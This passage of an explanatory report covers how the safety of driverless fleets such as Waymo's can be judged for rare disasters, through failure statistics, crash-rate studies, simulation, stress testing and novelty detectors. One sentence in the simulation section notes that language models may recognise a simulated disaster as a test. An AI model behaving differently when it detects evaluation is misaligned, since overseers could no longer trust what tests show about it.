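Software researchers met this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that some critical software needs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, restate the argument that demonstrating such "ultra-high reliability" would take an infeasibly long test without failures. For example, if a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without failure, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

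Strigini also worked on the 2020 paper, which offers a partial reply. Engineers know something about a car before it reaches public roads. For instance, they may have verified a fairly simple safety subsystem that stops the car. Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities, and nobody can justify them in detail.

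Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering target ε. The method then considers every set of probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. After n miles without failure, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

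Suppose the target is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets the target needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is no worse than human drivers. One who starts at 50 percent needs about 273 million miles, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 476 million. The 95 percent here is the probability that the car is no worse than human drivers, given the prior evidence. Kalra and Paddock's 95 percent instead limits how often an unsafe car would pass the test.

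The reduction in required miles disappears if someone dies during testing. Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for tests with failures, in which the assessor states the lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. If that rate is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, as in their example, a single death raises the first assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because, in the least favourable case, a car that met the target would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the tested car does not meet it.

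Incomplete records can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move. If a log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the assessor has to assume which type they were. Salako and Muhammad show that even assumptions meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was a failure, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

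The initial confidence is harder to justify for disasters. A subsystem that reliably stops the car is good evidence about collisions on an ordinary street. But much of the trouble in the San Francisco blackout came from cars that had stopped and were waiting, so the same subsystem would have given little reason for confidence there.

### One blackout, one observation

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but cars that share software and remote staff tend to succeed or fail together in a disaster. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two cars. Then m cars provide about as much information about the failure rate as

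m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cars. The San Francisco blackout affected 829 Waymo vehicles. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent observations. If they all succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and they are worth one.

Suppose an operator wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its fleet causes serious obstruction in fewer than one blackout in ten. Each blackout counts as one trial, however many cars are out. A fleet that fails in exactly one blackout in ten has a 5.2 percent chance of getting through 28 without failure and a 4.7 percent chance of getting through 29, so the operator needs 29 without failure. In a city with one large blackout every five years, that takes 145 years. Fifteen such cities have three blackouts a year between them, which reduces the time to about ten years. After a single blackout without failure, the operator can rule out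 only failure rates above 95 percent.

Combining results from several cities requires further assumptions. If one storm cuts the power in three cities and the same remote team serves all three, the operator may have only one observation, not three. The cities must also be similar enough for success in one to be evidence about another. A fleet that copes in a city with wide, flat streets and few traffic signals may still block traffic in a dense one.

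An earlier failure raises the requirement. If the operator counts one failed blackout, it needs 46 blackouts in total, with no other failures. If it excludes that failure because it has since repaired the fault, it may also have to exclude its successes from before the repair.

### Software updates and a changing world

The calculations so far assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers who wrote the Bayesian reply to Kalra and Paddock, defends this assumption as a useful check. If a company's evidence would be too little to support its claim even if all of it were relevant, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

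The strictest policy is to restart the count after every major update. With one update a year, the 15 cities in the example would have about three blackouts per software version. If the software got through all three without failing, that would show only that its failure rate is below 63 percent.

A less strict policy is to keep the old evidence but lower the confidence it supports after each update. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the old version's failure rate is below the limit, and 98 percent confident that the update did not increase it. The assessor can then be at least 93 percent confident that the new version's failure rate is below the limit, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 7 percent. After ten such updates, this minimum falls to 75 percent. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to include beliefs about failure rates before and after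 a change. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that reduces the loss of confidence when there is good reason to expect an improvement.

The 98 percent figure is hard to justify for disasters. Engineers can compare two versions of a driving system over millions of ordinary miles, but versions that perform equally well there may still behave differently at a flooded junction.

Old evidence can also lose its value even if the software doesn't change. A procedure that works for a small fleet can overload the remote staff of a larger one, as Waymo's confirmation checks did during the blackout. Success with 200 cars is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will work with 800.

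This also limits what a company can learn by expanding gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as safe operation increases confidence that further operation will be safe. Gradual expansion limits the harm from faults that appear in ordinary driving. It gives less protection against a fault that appears only in a large fleet, because each expansion creates the conditions for it.

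### What crash rates show

There is now much more evidence about ordinary driving than Kalra and Paddock had. The newest independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own published analysis had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The table gives crash rates per million miles.

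| Outcome | Calculated by | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Crash with any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

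The intervals in the last two rows are approximate. They are based on the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply, which are about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. The intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rates, which are also estimates.

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave many crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. The comparison depends on these judgements, and it uses mileage from Waymo because no other company published comparable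 figures. Waymo's own analysis gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the any-injury comparison, it also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes.

The two analyses used different methods and covered different periods, but both found a large reduction, so chance or one questionable choice is unlikely to explain it. The results varied between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Some of the reduction in injuries arises because Waymo cars often travel empty, and 31 of the 64 that crashed were empty at the time. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 percent, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone is in its car.

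The evidence about deaths is still weak. None of the crashes in the IIHS study was fatal. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the company says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its total also combines many versions of the software.

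These rates provide almost no information about floods. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and researchers can't calculate a wet-road crash rate because they have no mileage figures by road condition. Even a large increase in danger could go unnoticed. If one mile in 100,000 were through a flood, Waymo would have driven about 2,700 such miles. If its cars were 100 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere, we would still expect only about 0.18 such crashes, with an 83 percent chance of seeing none. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, which removes some of the most informative miles from the data.

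Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine for ten minutes or driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anything. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways, according to Scripps News. The same article gave Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes, which is compatible with the regulator's claim because it covers only surface streets.

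### Does the average matter more?

One reply is that total harm matters most, and ordinary crashes cause far more of it than rare disasters do. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which published the piece, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers now could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

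If Waymo's figures are right, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A failure in a disaster would have to cause as much harm as about 55 serious crashes to cancel that benefit. As far as public reports show, Waymo's cars did not cause nearly that much harm in either the 2025 blackout or the 2026 floods.

Human drivers also make fatal mistakes in floods. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that more than half of flood drownings occur when someone drives into dangerous water. This estimate does not give a rate per mile to compare with a driverless fleet's. Data on wet roads have the same limitation. Teoh and colleagues found that 4.9 percent of human crashes and 3.1 percent of Waymo's were on wet roads, but these shares do not show which drives better in the rain unless we also know how many miles each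 drove on wet roads.

The argument about total harm is a good reason to let a fleet with this record drive on ordinary days. It is a weaker reason to let the fleet drive through a disaster, because the operator can suspend service for a few days a year and keep most of the benefit. Suspension also has a drawback, because some passengers will drive themselves or ride with another person instead. Whether it is better to suspend service also depends on how much harm a fleet could do on its worst night, including delays to ambulances, which crash data do not measure. Driving more miles on ordinary days would make the estimated benefit more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about that harm.

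### Staged tests

Engineers can create some rare conditions instead of waiting for them. Kalra and Paddock give the example of airbags, which manufacturers test at different temperatures and in laboratory crashes. This works because an airbag is fairly simple and engineers can define the conditions it will meet. They cannot test a driverless car this way for everything it might encounter, but they can stage parts of a disaster.

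| Test | What it can reproduce | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Water of known depth, dark signals, smoke, debris | A whole city's traffic, and hazards nobody thought to build |
| Fault injection: causing a fault on purpose | A lost connection, a blocked camera, late answers from remote staff | Unknown faults, and combinations nobody tried |
| Emergency drill | Communication with firefighters, retrieval of stopped cars, a surge of requests | Surprise, exhaustion, and staff whose own homes are in danger |

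The main advantage of staging rare events on a test track is speed. A team might drive a car towards a flooded stretch of track 29 times in a day, while encountering 29 natural floods could take decades. But if the water, light and speed are the same each time, the software will probably respond in nearly the same way, and the 29 runs may provide little more evidence than one. The formula for correlated cars also applies to repeated runs. Engineers learn more by varying the depth, the reflections on the surface, the speed and the type of road.

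A test can miss a fault if it is run under the wrong conditions. Waymo's recall after the San Antonio flood, for example, concerned driving on faster roads. A track test simulating a quiet residential street could have missed the defect, even with the same depth of water.

Fault injection is most useful for testing a fallback, which may hardly ever operate in normal service. An operator can cut the connection to ten cars at a quiet hour and see where they stop. If they stop in traffic lanes, the operator has found a problem without needing any statistics. But even if they all pull over, the operator does not know what 800 cars would do when the kerbs are full and other drivers are trying to leave the city. It can test the queue separately by sending remote staff 800 simulated requests, but the two tests will not show how stopped cars and slow answers make each other worse.

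Drills include the people the fleet depends on. Firefighters can check whether they know how to move a car that does not respond, and remote staff can practise working without their usual maps. However, participants usually know that a drill is coming, and organisers are unlikely to block real ambulances for a test. Good performance in a drill is therefore better evidence that people know the procedure than that they will be able to follow it in an earthquake.

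Staged tests can also provide the prior evidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. In the blackout example, suppose tests and drills justified 90 percent confidence that the fleet fails in no more than one blackout in 100. The operator would then need eight real blackouts without failure, instead of 29, to be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than one in ten. The 15 cities would together have eight blackouts in less than three years. If the tests justified only 50 percent confidence, the operator would need 31 blackouts without failure, so the tests would save no time.

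## What can simulation show, and where does it mislead?

A team with a test track might stage a few dozen floods in a week. With a simulator, which replaces some or all of the real world with a computer model, it can run thousands in a day without endangering anyone. The results are useful only if the system would behave much the same way in a real flood. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart the reality gap, and they describe two ways it can mislead testers. If the simulator is gentler than reality, the system's failures never show up and testers gain false confidence. Faults in the simulator can also raise false alarms, which leave engineers working on failures that never happen on a road.

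### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators replay recordings. OpenAI replays conversations, and car companies replay recorded trips. Recorded events really happened, so nobody has to guess how people behave. But the other road users in a recording cannot react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind it keeps going and may pass straight through it. Engineers can also rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and view it from new positions. Waymo points out that these images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the cameras did not record everything visible from the new positions.

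The choice of recordings also matters. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, chose 118 test cases from 55,920 segments of ordinary driving and 90 crashes, all recorded in a large American study of human drivers. They wanted a small set that matched everyday driving but still included unusual, risky moments. They left out segments with an average speed of 5 miles per hour or less, as well as incidents involving only one vehicle. These exclusions are sensible for comparing a driverless car with human drivers in moving traffic, but they would rule out a car creeping through a blacked-out junction or one swept away by a flood.

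In a physics-based simulator, programmers write the rules for how light, tyres, vehicles and people behave. Engineers can then set the fog, the grip of the road or the speed of a pedestrian to any value, including values nobody has recorded. Physics-based weather models work on the same principle. But programmers have to write code for every effect. If they leave out how water lifts a car, for example, a simulated car that enters a river will stay on the bottom when a real one might float.

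A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that generates what the system's sensors would pick up next. In February 2026, Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a drive out of a fire, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water.

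Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving is limited to situations its cars have met, whereas general video covers much more. However, a video of a flooded street shows what the water looks like but seldom how deep it is or when a car would start to float. The simulated lidar data are even harder to check, because Waymo's cars have recorded few such scenes, if any. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement.

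Two months later, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a fast road, or it may have done so and seen the simulated car stop. The real car detected the water, so the fault lay in its decision to continue. Even a simulator with crude graphics can test that kind of decision, if someone thinks to include a flooded, fast road.

### Searching for rare failures

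Running ordinary simulated traffic until something goes wrong is slow, for the same reason that counting rare failures on real roads is slow. Adaptive stress testing is faster because a search program causes the trouble on purpose. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in 2018. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, it works roughly as follows:

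1. At each step of the simulation, the search program chooses disturbances, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's distance measurement.
2. The simulator moves everything forward, and the car's software responds.
3. The program loses points for each disturbance, and it loses more for improbable ones.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses many more points, depending on how far the car stayed from the pedestrian.
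5. The program starts again and adjusts its choices so as to lose fewer points.

The points in the third step are logarithms of probabilities, so their sum reflects the probability of the whole sequence. A crash that needs one disturbance with a 1 in 1,000 chance loses 6.9 points, while a crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a 1 in 50 chance, loses 11.7. The program therefore favours the first crash, which is 125 times more likely.

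Without this penalty, a search can settle on crashes that real traffic would hardly ever produce. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues, reports a preliminary experiment with such a search. The program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and earned a reward only when that car crashed. In one crash it found, three vehicles together boxed the car in.

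Adaptive stress testing finds a likely path to a failure, but it does not give the failure rate, because there may be many other paths. Importance sampling does estimate the rate. Testers make dangerous situations more common than they really are, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. After n runs,

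failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 5 percent of those trips and in no others. The true rate is one crash in 200,000 trips, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain no crash. If the simulator makes the driver brake hard in half of the trips, 10,000 trips contain about 5,000 cases of hard braking and 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000, which matches the true rate. The method works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur and lead to a failure.

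In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, so the researchers discarded more than 99 percent of the time steps from the training data. In the basic test, the car drove 400 metres along a highway with two lanes. It crashed in 0.32 percent of runs with the trained vehicles, compared with about one in 6 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Measuring the crash rate to within 30 percent took about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic.

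The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software received the positions of virtual vehicles. The team reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary virtual traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

One version of the training method made the tested car look safer than it was. The researchers could detect the error because they had also run 234 million trips in ordinary simulated traffic and could compare the rates. This check may take too much computation with a more complicated simulator or a rarer failure.

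*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, proposes a scheme for independent assessors. A car first takes something like a driving-licence test, with set situations at several levels of risk. It then drives in simulated traffic, where assessors use importance sampling to estimate its crash rate and may also find unexpected failures. Liu and colleagues warn against testing only extreme cases, and cite a study in which more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

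### Generating extreme weather

Climate researchers face the same problem when they study heat waves too rare to appear in the record. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a summer in parallel in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. At set times, an AI weather model forecast how each simulation would develop. The method duplicated those on course for a heat wave, ended some of the others, and corrected the probabilities afterwards.

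With these 400 simulations, the team could estimate the severity of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, and the results matched a reference set of 50,000 ordinary simulations. An ordinary set of 400 gave accurate estimates only for heat waves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. When the researchers guided the search by the current temperature instead of an AI forecast, the results wrongly suggested an upper limit on how severe heat waves could become. On its own, the AI model gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that PlaSim produces every few decades, but its forecasts were good enough to guide the search. Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not examine how well PlaSim's rarest heat waves match those of the real climate.

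Hakim and Agrawal search for a single extreme storm rather than estimate how often such storms occur. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and reached Canada. They wanted to know what small change in the atmosphere would have sent it west into the United States, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a learned component. A computer can calculate how a slight change in each of the model's starting values would alter its forecast for two days later.

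Their program makes a forecast and scores it by how far the pressure near Sandy's landfall is from a very low target. It then changes the starting values slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the process 1,000 times. A penalty for large changes keeps the starting values close to the real ones.

The altered Fiona turned west, and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes also produced storms with lower pressure than Sandy's. The storm's severity depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose. Fiona's pressure fell only to about 940 hectopascals with a penalty five times as large, and to 896 with no penalty.

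StormGen generates rainfall instead of wind and pressure. It takes the first hours of a real storm and produces many versions of how the rest might unfold. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They developed it from ten years of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas. To test it beyond its training data, they withheld from training the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

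For Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rainfall from around the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations. Over two watersheds in Houston, the median rainfall in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The reference value was 168 mm, within the range but well below the median. It comes from one-hour forecasts by a weather model that takes in observations, so it is not a direct measurement either.

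This was an easier test than the earlier experiment, in which FourCastNet could not forecast the strongest cyclones after training without them. FourCastNet had to forecast each storm correctly, while the researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm and looked at 64 attempts. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too wet, which could by itself produce a storm like Harvey. They advise against using its storms to estimate how often such rain will fall until this tendency is corrected. They also report that additional storms filled gaps in a flood-planning exercise, but they used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's, so the exercise is not evidence about StormGen itself.

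In another experiment, they adjusted many storms to the same total of 429 mm in 24 hours. The peak flow out of the watersheds still varied by more than a factor of two, depending on when and where the rain fell. A flood test that varied only the total rainfall would miss this.

### What simulations leave out or get wrong

A search can vary only what the simulator contains. Feng and colleagues describe six groups of driving conditions, including weather and road rules, but their simulator varied only two, the road layout and the moving vehicles. If the simulated traffic never includes a flood, the estimated crash rate includes no flood crashes, however many runs the testers make. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match on average the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic, not the rate on real roads. World models make it easier to add a missing condition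 because an engineer can describe nearly anything in words, but the engineer still has to think of the condition.

A simulator may include a condition but represent it badly. For example, a simulated camera may show wildfire smoke only as a grey haze, while near a real wildfire the light may also turn orange and soot may collect on the lens. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which failures found in simulation only partly reappeared on physical vehicles. Looking at the images is not a sufficient check, because a neural network may rely on details that people ignore. Language models pose a further difficulty because they may recognise a simulated disaster as a test.

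The probabilities can also be wrong. In the braking example, if drivers brake hard ten times as often as the simulator assumes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. A gray swan may have no usable probability. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes to Fiona's starting conditions, each about as large as the change their search had found, and none produced a similar storm. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3 percent of such random changes would do so. This figure is not the chance of the storm in nature, because the atmosphere does not vary the way the random changes did.

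Searches make some of these errors worse. The search program is rewarded for a bad outcome whether the tested system or a flaw in the simulator caused it. If simulated pedestrians can change direction instantly, the search may find crashes that depend on those instant turns. Hakim and Agrawal had a mild form of this problem, in which short-lived noise built up in the starting conditions as the search went on unless they added a penalty on rapid changes in the first hour. They recognised the noise and suppressed it, but a flaw that resembles a real hazard would be harder to spot. The danger may be greater with world models, because a search can push them towards unusual scenes, where neural networks are least reliable.

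Most driving simulators also leave out much of what the car depends on. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts, which are the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and its computer and software. Their list doesn't include remote staff or the mobile network. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic signal in San Francisco would probably have shown the car crossing correctly. Engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars waiting for responses from a limited number of remote staff to reproduce what happened in the blackout. A simple program without realistic images could have done this.

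### Comparing simulated and real results

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the reality gap in driving. Of these, 94 percent report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one type of measure (sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes). A study may therefore show that its simulated images have become more realistic without showing that a car would pass or fail the same tests on a real road.

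People's behaviour just before a crash is also hard to reproduce. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which uses records of real crashes to generate simulated ones. The proportion of emergency responses was 22 percent in the simulated crashes and 32 percent in real ones. Without the crash records, the simulated proportion fell to 12 percent. The records halved the error but did not remove it, even for a type of event with plenty of records.

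Simulated results can be useful even if they are consistently wrong, provided that testers have some real results to correct them. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical technique called control variates for this. In its simplest form,

estimate = real average + (average of all simulated runs − average of the simulated runs that match real ones)

Suppose a car brakes hard in 8 of 100 real trips, and in 10 when engineers simulate the same trips. Over 100,000 simulated trips, it brakes hard in 12 percent. The estimated real-world rate is 8 + (12 − 10) = 10 percent. The difference between the two simulated rates corrects for the chance that the 100 real trips were easier than usual. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, the best version of this method is about as precise as using five times as many real trips.

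The theory behind *Sim2Val* assumes that all the trips come from the distribution the testers care about, and it covers only averages, not worst cases. Both limits matter for disasters. An operator with no real trips through a flood can't correct the simulated ones, and a correction that works on dry roads may not work in deep water.

World models have had some success in predicting how well robots will perform. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics researchers tested eight versions of a robot's control software in scenes generated by Veo, the company's video model, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulations could predict which versions would do better, including with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Ranking versions is easier than estimating how often one will fail. The researchers could also check their predictions about an unfamiliar object by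 putting one in front of the robot, but they can't create a tornado to check a simulated one.

### Validating a simulator where no data exist

Testers most need a simulator for conditions they cannot observe, but they cannot check it against reality in those conditions. Matching data from ordinary days does not show that a simulator is accurate there, because two simulators can match every recorded trip and still predict different outcomes in a flood. Similarly, two models can pass the same held-out test and behave differently in other conditions.

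Engineers can check a simulator against physical laws even when they have no data from the whole event, because those laws still hold during a disaster. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water, so a two-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres starts to float when the water is about 25 cm above that underside, if little has leaked in. Engineers can therefore tell, without having seen the flood, that a simulator is wrong if it shows the same car driving steadily through a metre of water.

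Engineers can also test each part of the simulation separately. They can measure how well tyres grip under water, photograph real smoke with the car's camera, and record what a lidar returns from a flooded stretch of track. The simulated flood is unreliable if its parts do not match these measurements. Even if they match, the simulator may still be wrong about how the parts affect each other, for example when spray from the wheels covers the camera.

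Partial comparisons also help. Hakim and Agrawal ran their altered Fiona in two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned components were trained separately. The central pressure was 927 and 929 hectopascals, close to the 919 in the original run. They also compared the trough with weather-balloon records. Its temperature fell to −22 °C about 5.5 km up, and the record low for that date and time at one station in Virginia is −21 °C, so the trough is not far outside what people have observed.

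However, the model made Fiona too weak. Its grid cells are about 300 km wide, too coarse to show a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's central pressure was 985 to 990 hectopascals for most of the two days, while the real storm's was 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal call this a major weakness and want to see the storm simulated in a finer traditional model. The checks make the storm's track and its merger with the trough fairly credible, but they support its exact strength much less.

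A failure in simulation is easier to confirm than a success. If a simulated car drives into deep water, engineers can recreate that situation on a track and check whether the real car does the same. If the simulated car stops safely in a million floods, no single track test can confirm the result, because the simulation could be wrong about any of the floods or about something they all share.

### How regulators combine the evidence

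Regulators therefore avoid relying on simulation alone. WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules, has developed a multi-pillar approach to approving automated vehicles. It starts with a catalogue of driving scenarios and combines simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform after approval. A company that relies on simulated results must show that its simulator is credible for that purpose. WP.29 has since drafted binding international rules based on this approach.

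For deep water, a company could use simulation to vary the depth, speed and type of road over thousands of runs, then repeat some of the most worrying ones on a track. Tests on public roads would add little, since few would encounter a flood. Auditors could ask why the company simulated some roads and not others, and what happens if the car loses its connection. They could also ask about remote staff and the size of the fleet, which tests of a single vehicle do not cover. Reports from cars in service can reveal a fault that all the earlier checks missed, but only after a car has encountered deep water.

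## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely?

Even a thoroughly tested system will sometimes encounter conditions that its tests and simulations did not include. Safety then depends on whether the system detects the problem and how it responds, and either step can fail on its own. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but kept driving. A good fallback can also go unused because the system does not detect the problem.

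### How out-of-distribution detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. Developers choose a threshold, and the system treats any input beyond it as novel. The simplest detectors use a classifier's own confidence. The classifier computes a raw score f_k(x) for each of its K categories, then turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

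confidence in category k = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

If even the highest probability is low, the input may be novel.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores and discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −ln[exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Networks tend to give larger raw scores to inputs that match patterns from their training. Larger scores mean lower energy, so low energy suggests a familiar input. In a classifier with two categories, raw scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3 percent, and so do raw scores of 6 and 1. The energies are about −10 and −6, so a detector with its threshold at −8 would flag only the second input as unfamiliar.

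Other detectors measure how far a new picture is from the training examples. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it picks a category. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from the new picture's features to the closest ones. This can fail because the network learned its features to separate the known categories. If it tells cats from dogs by their ears and snouts, it may give a bear features close to a dog's, and the detector may not flag the bear as unfamiliar.

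Developers can also train several models and check whether they disagree, which is more likely when an input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues found that separately trained copies of one image classifier disagreed more often on photographs of objects in unusual settings. However, copies that rely on the same shortcut can agree on a wrong answer. *COOkeD* (2025) reduces this risk by combining an ordinary classifier with CLIP, which was trained on different data.

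### High confidence far from the training data

Confidence can be most misleading on the most extreme inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if an input grows in almost any direction, a classifier built from ReLU units eventually becomes almost certain of one category. Such a network becomes linear far enough out, so each raw score changes at a constant rate and the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. If the gap between two categories' scores widens by 0.5 for each unit of distance, confidence is 73 percent at a distance of 2, 99.3 percent at 10 and 99.995 percent at 20. The result holds as long as the categories' scores change at different rates, which is true of nearly every trained network.

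Rescaling the raw scores doesn't help, because confidence still approaches 100 percent. Energy can also fail. If the largest raw score keeps rising, the energy keeps falling, and the detector rates the input as increasingly familiar.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, such as river gauge readings. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Kang and colleagues found that image classifiers often became less confident as pictures became stranger.

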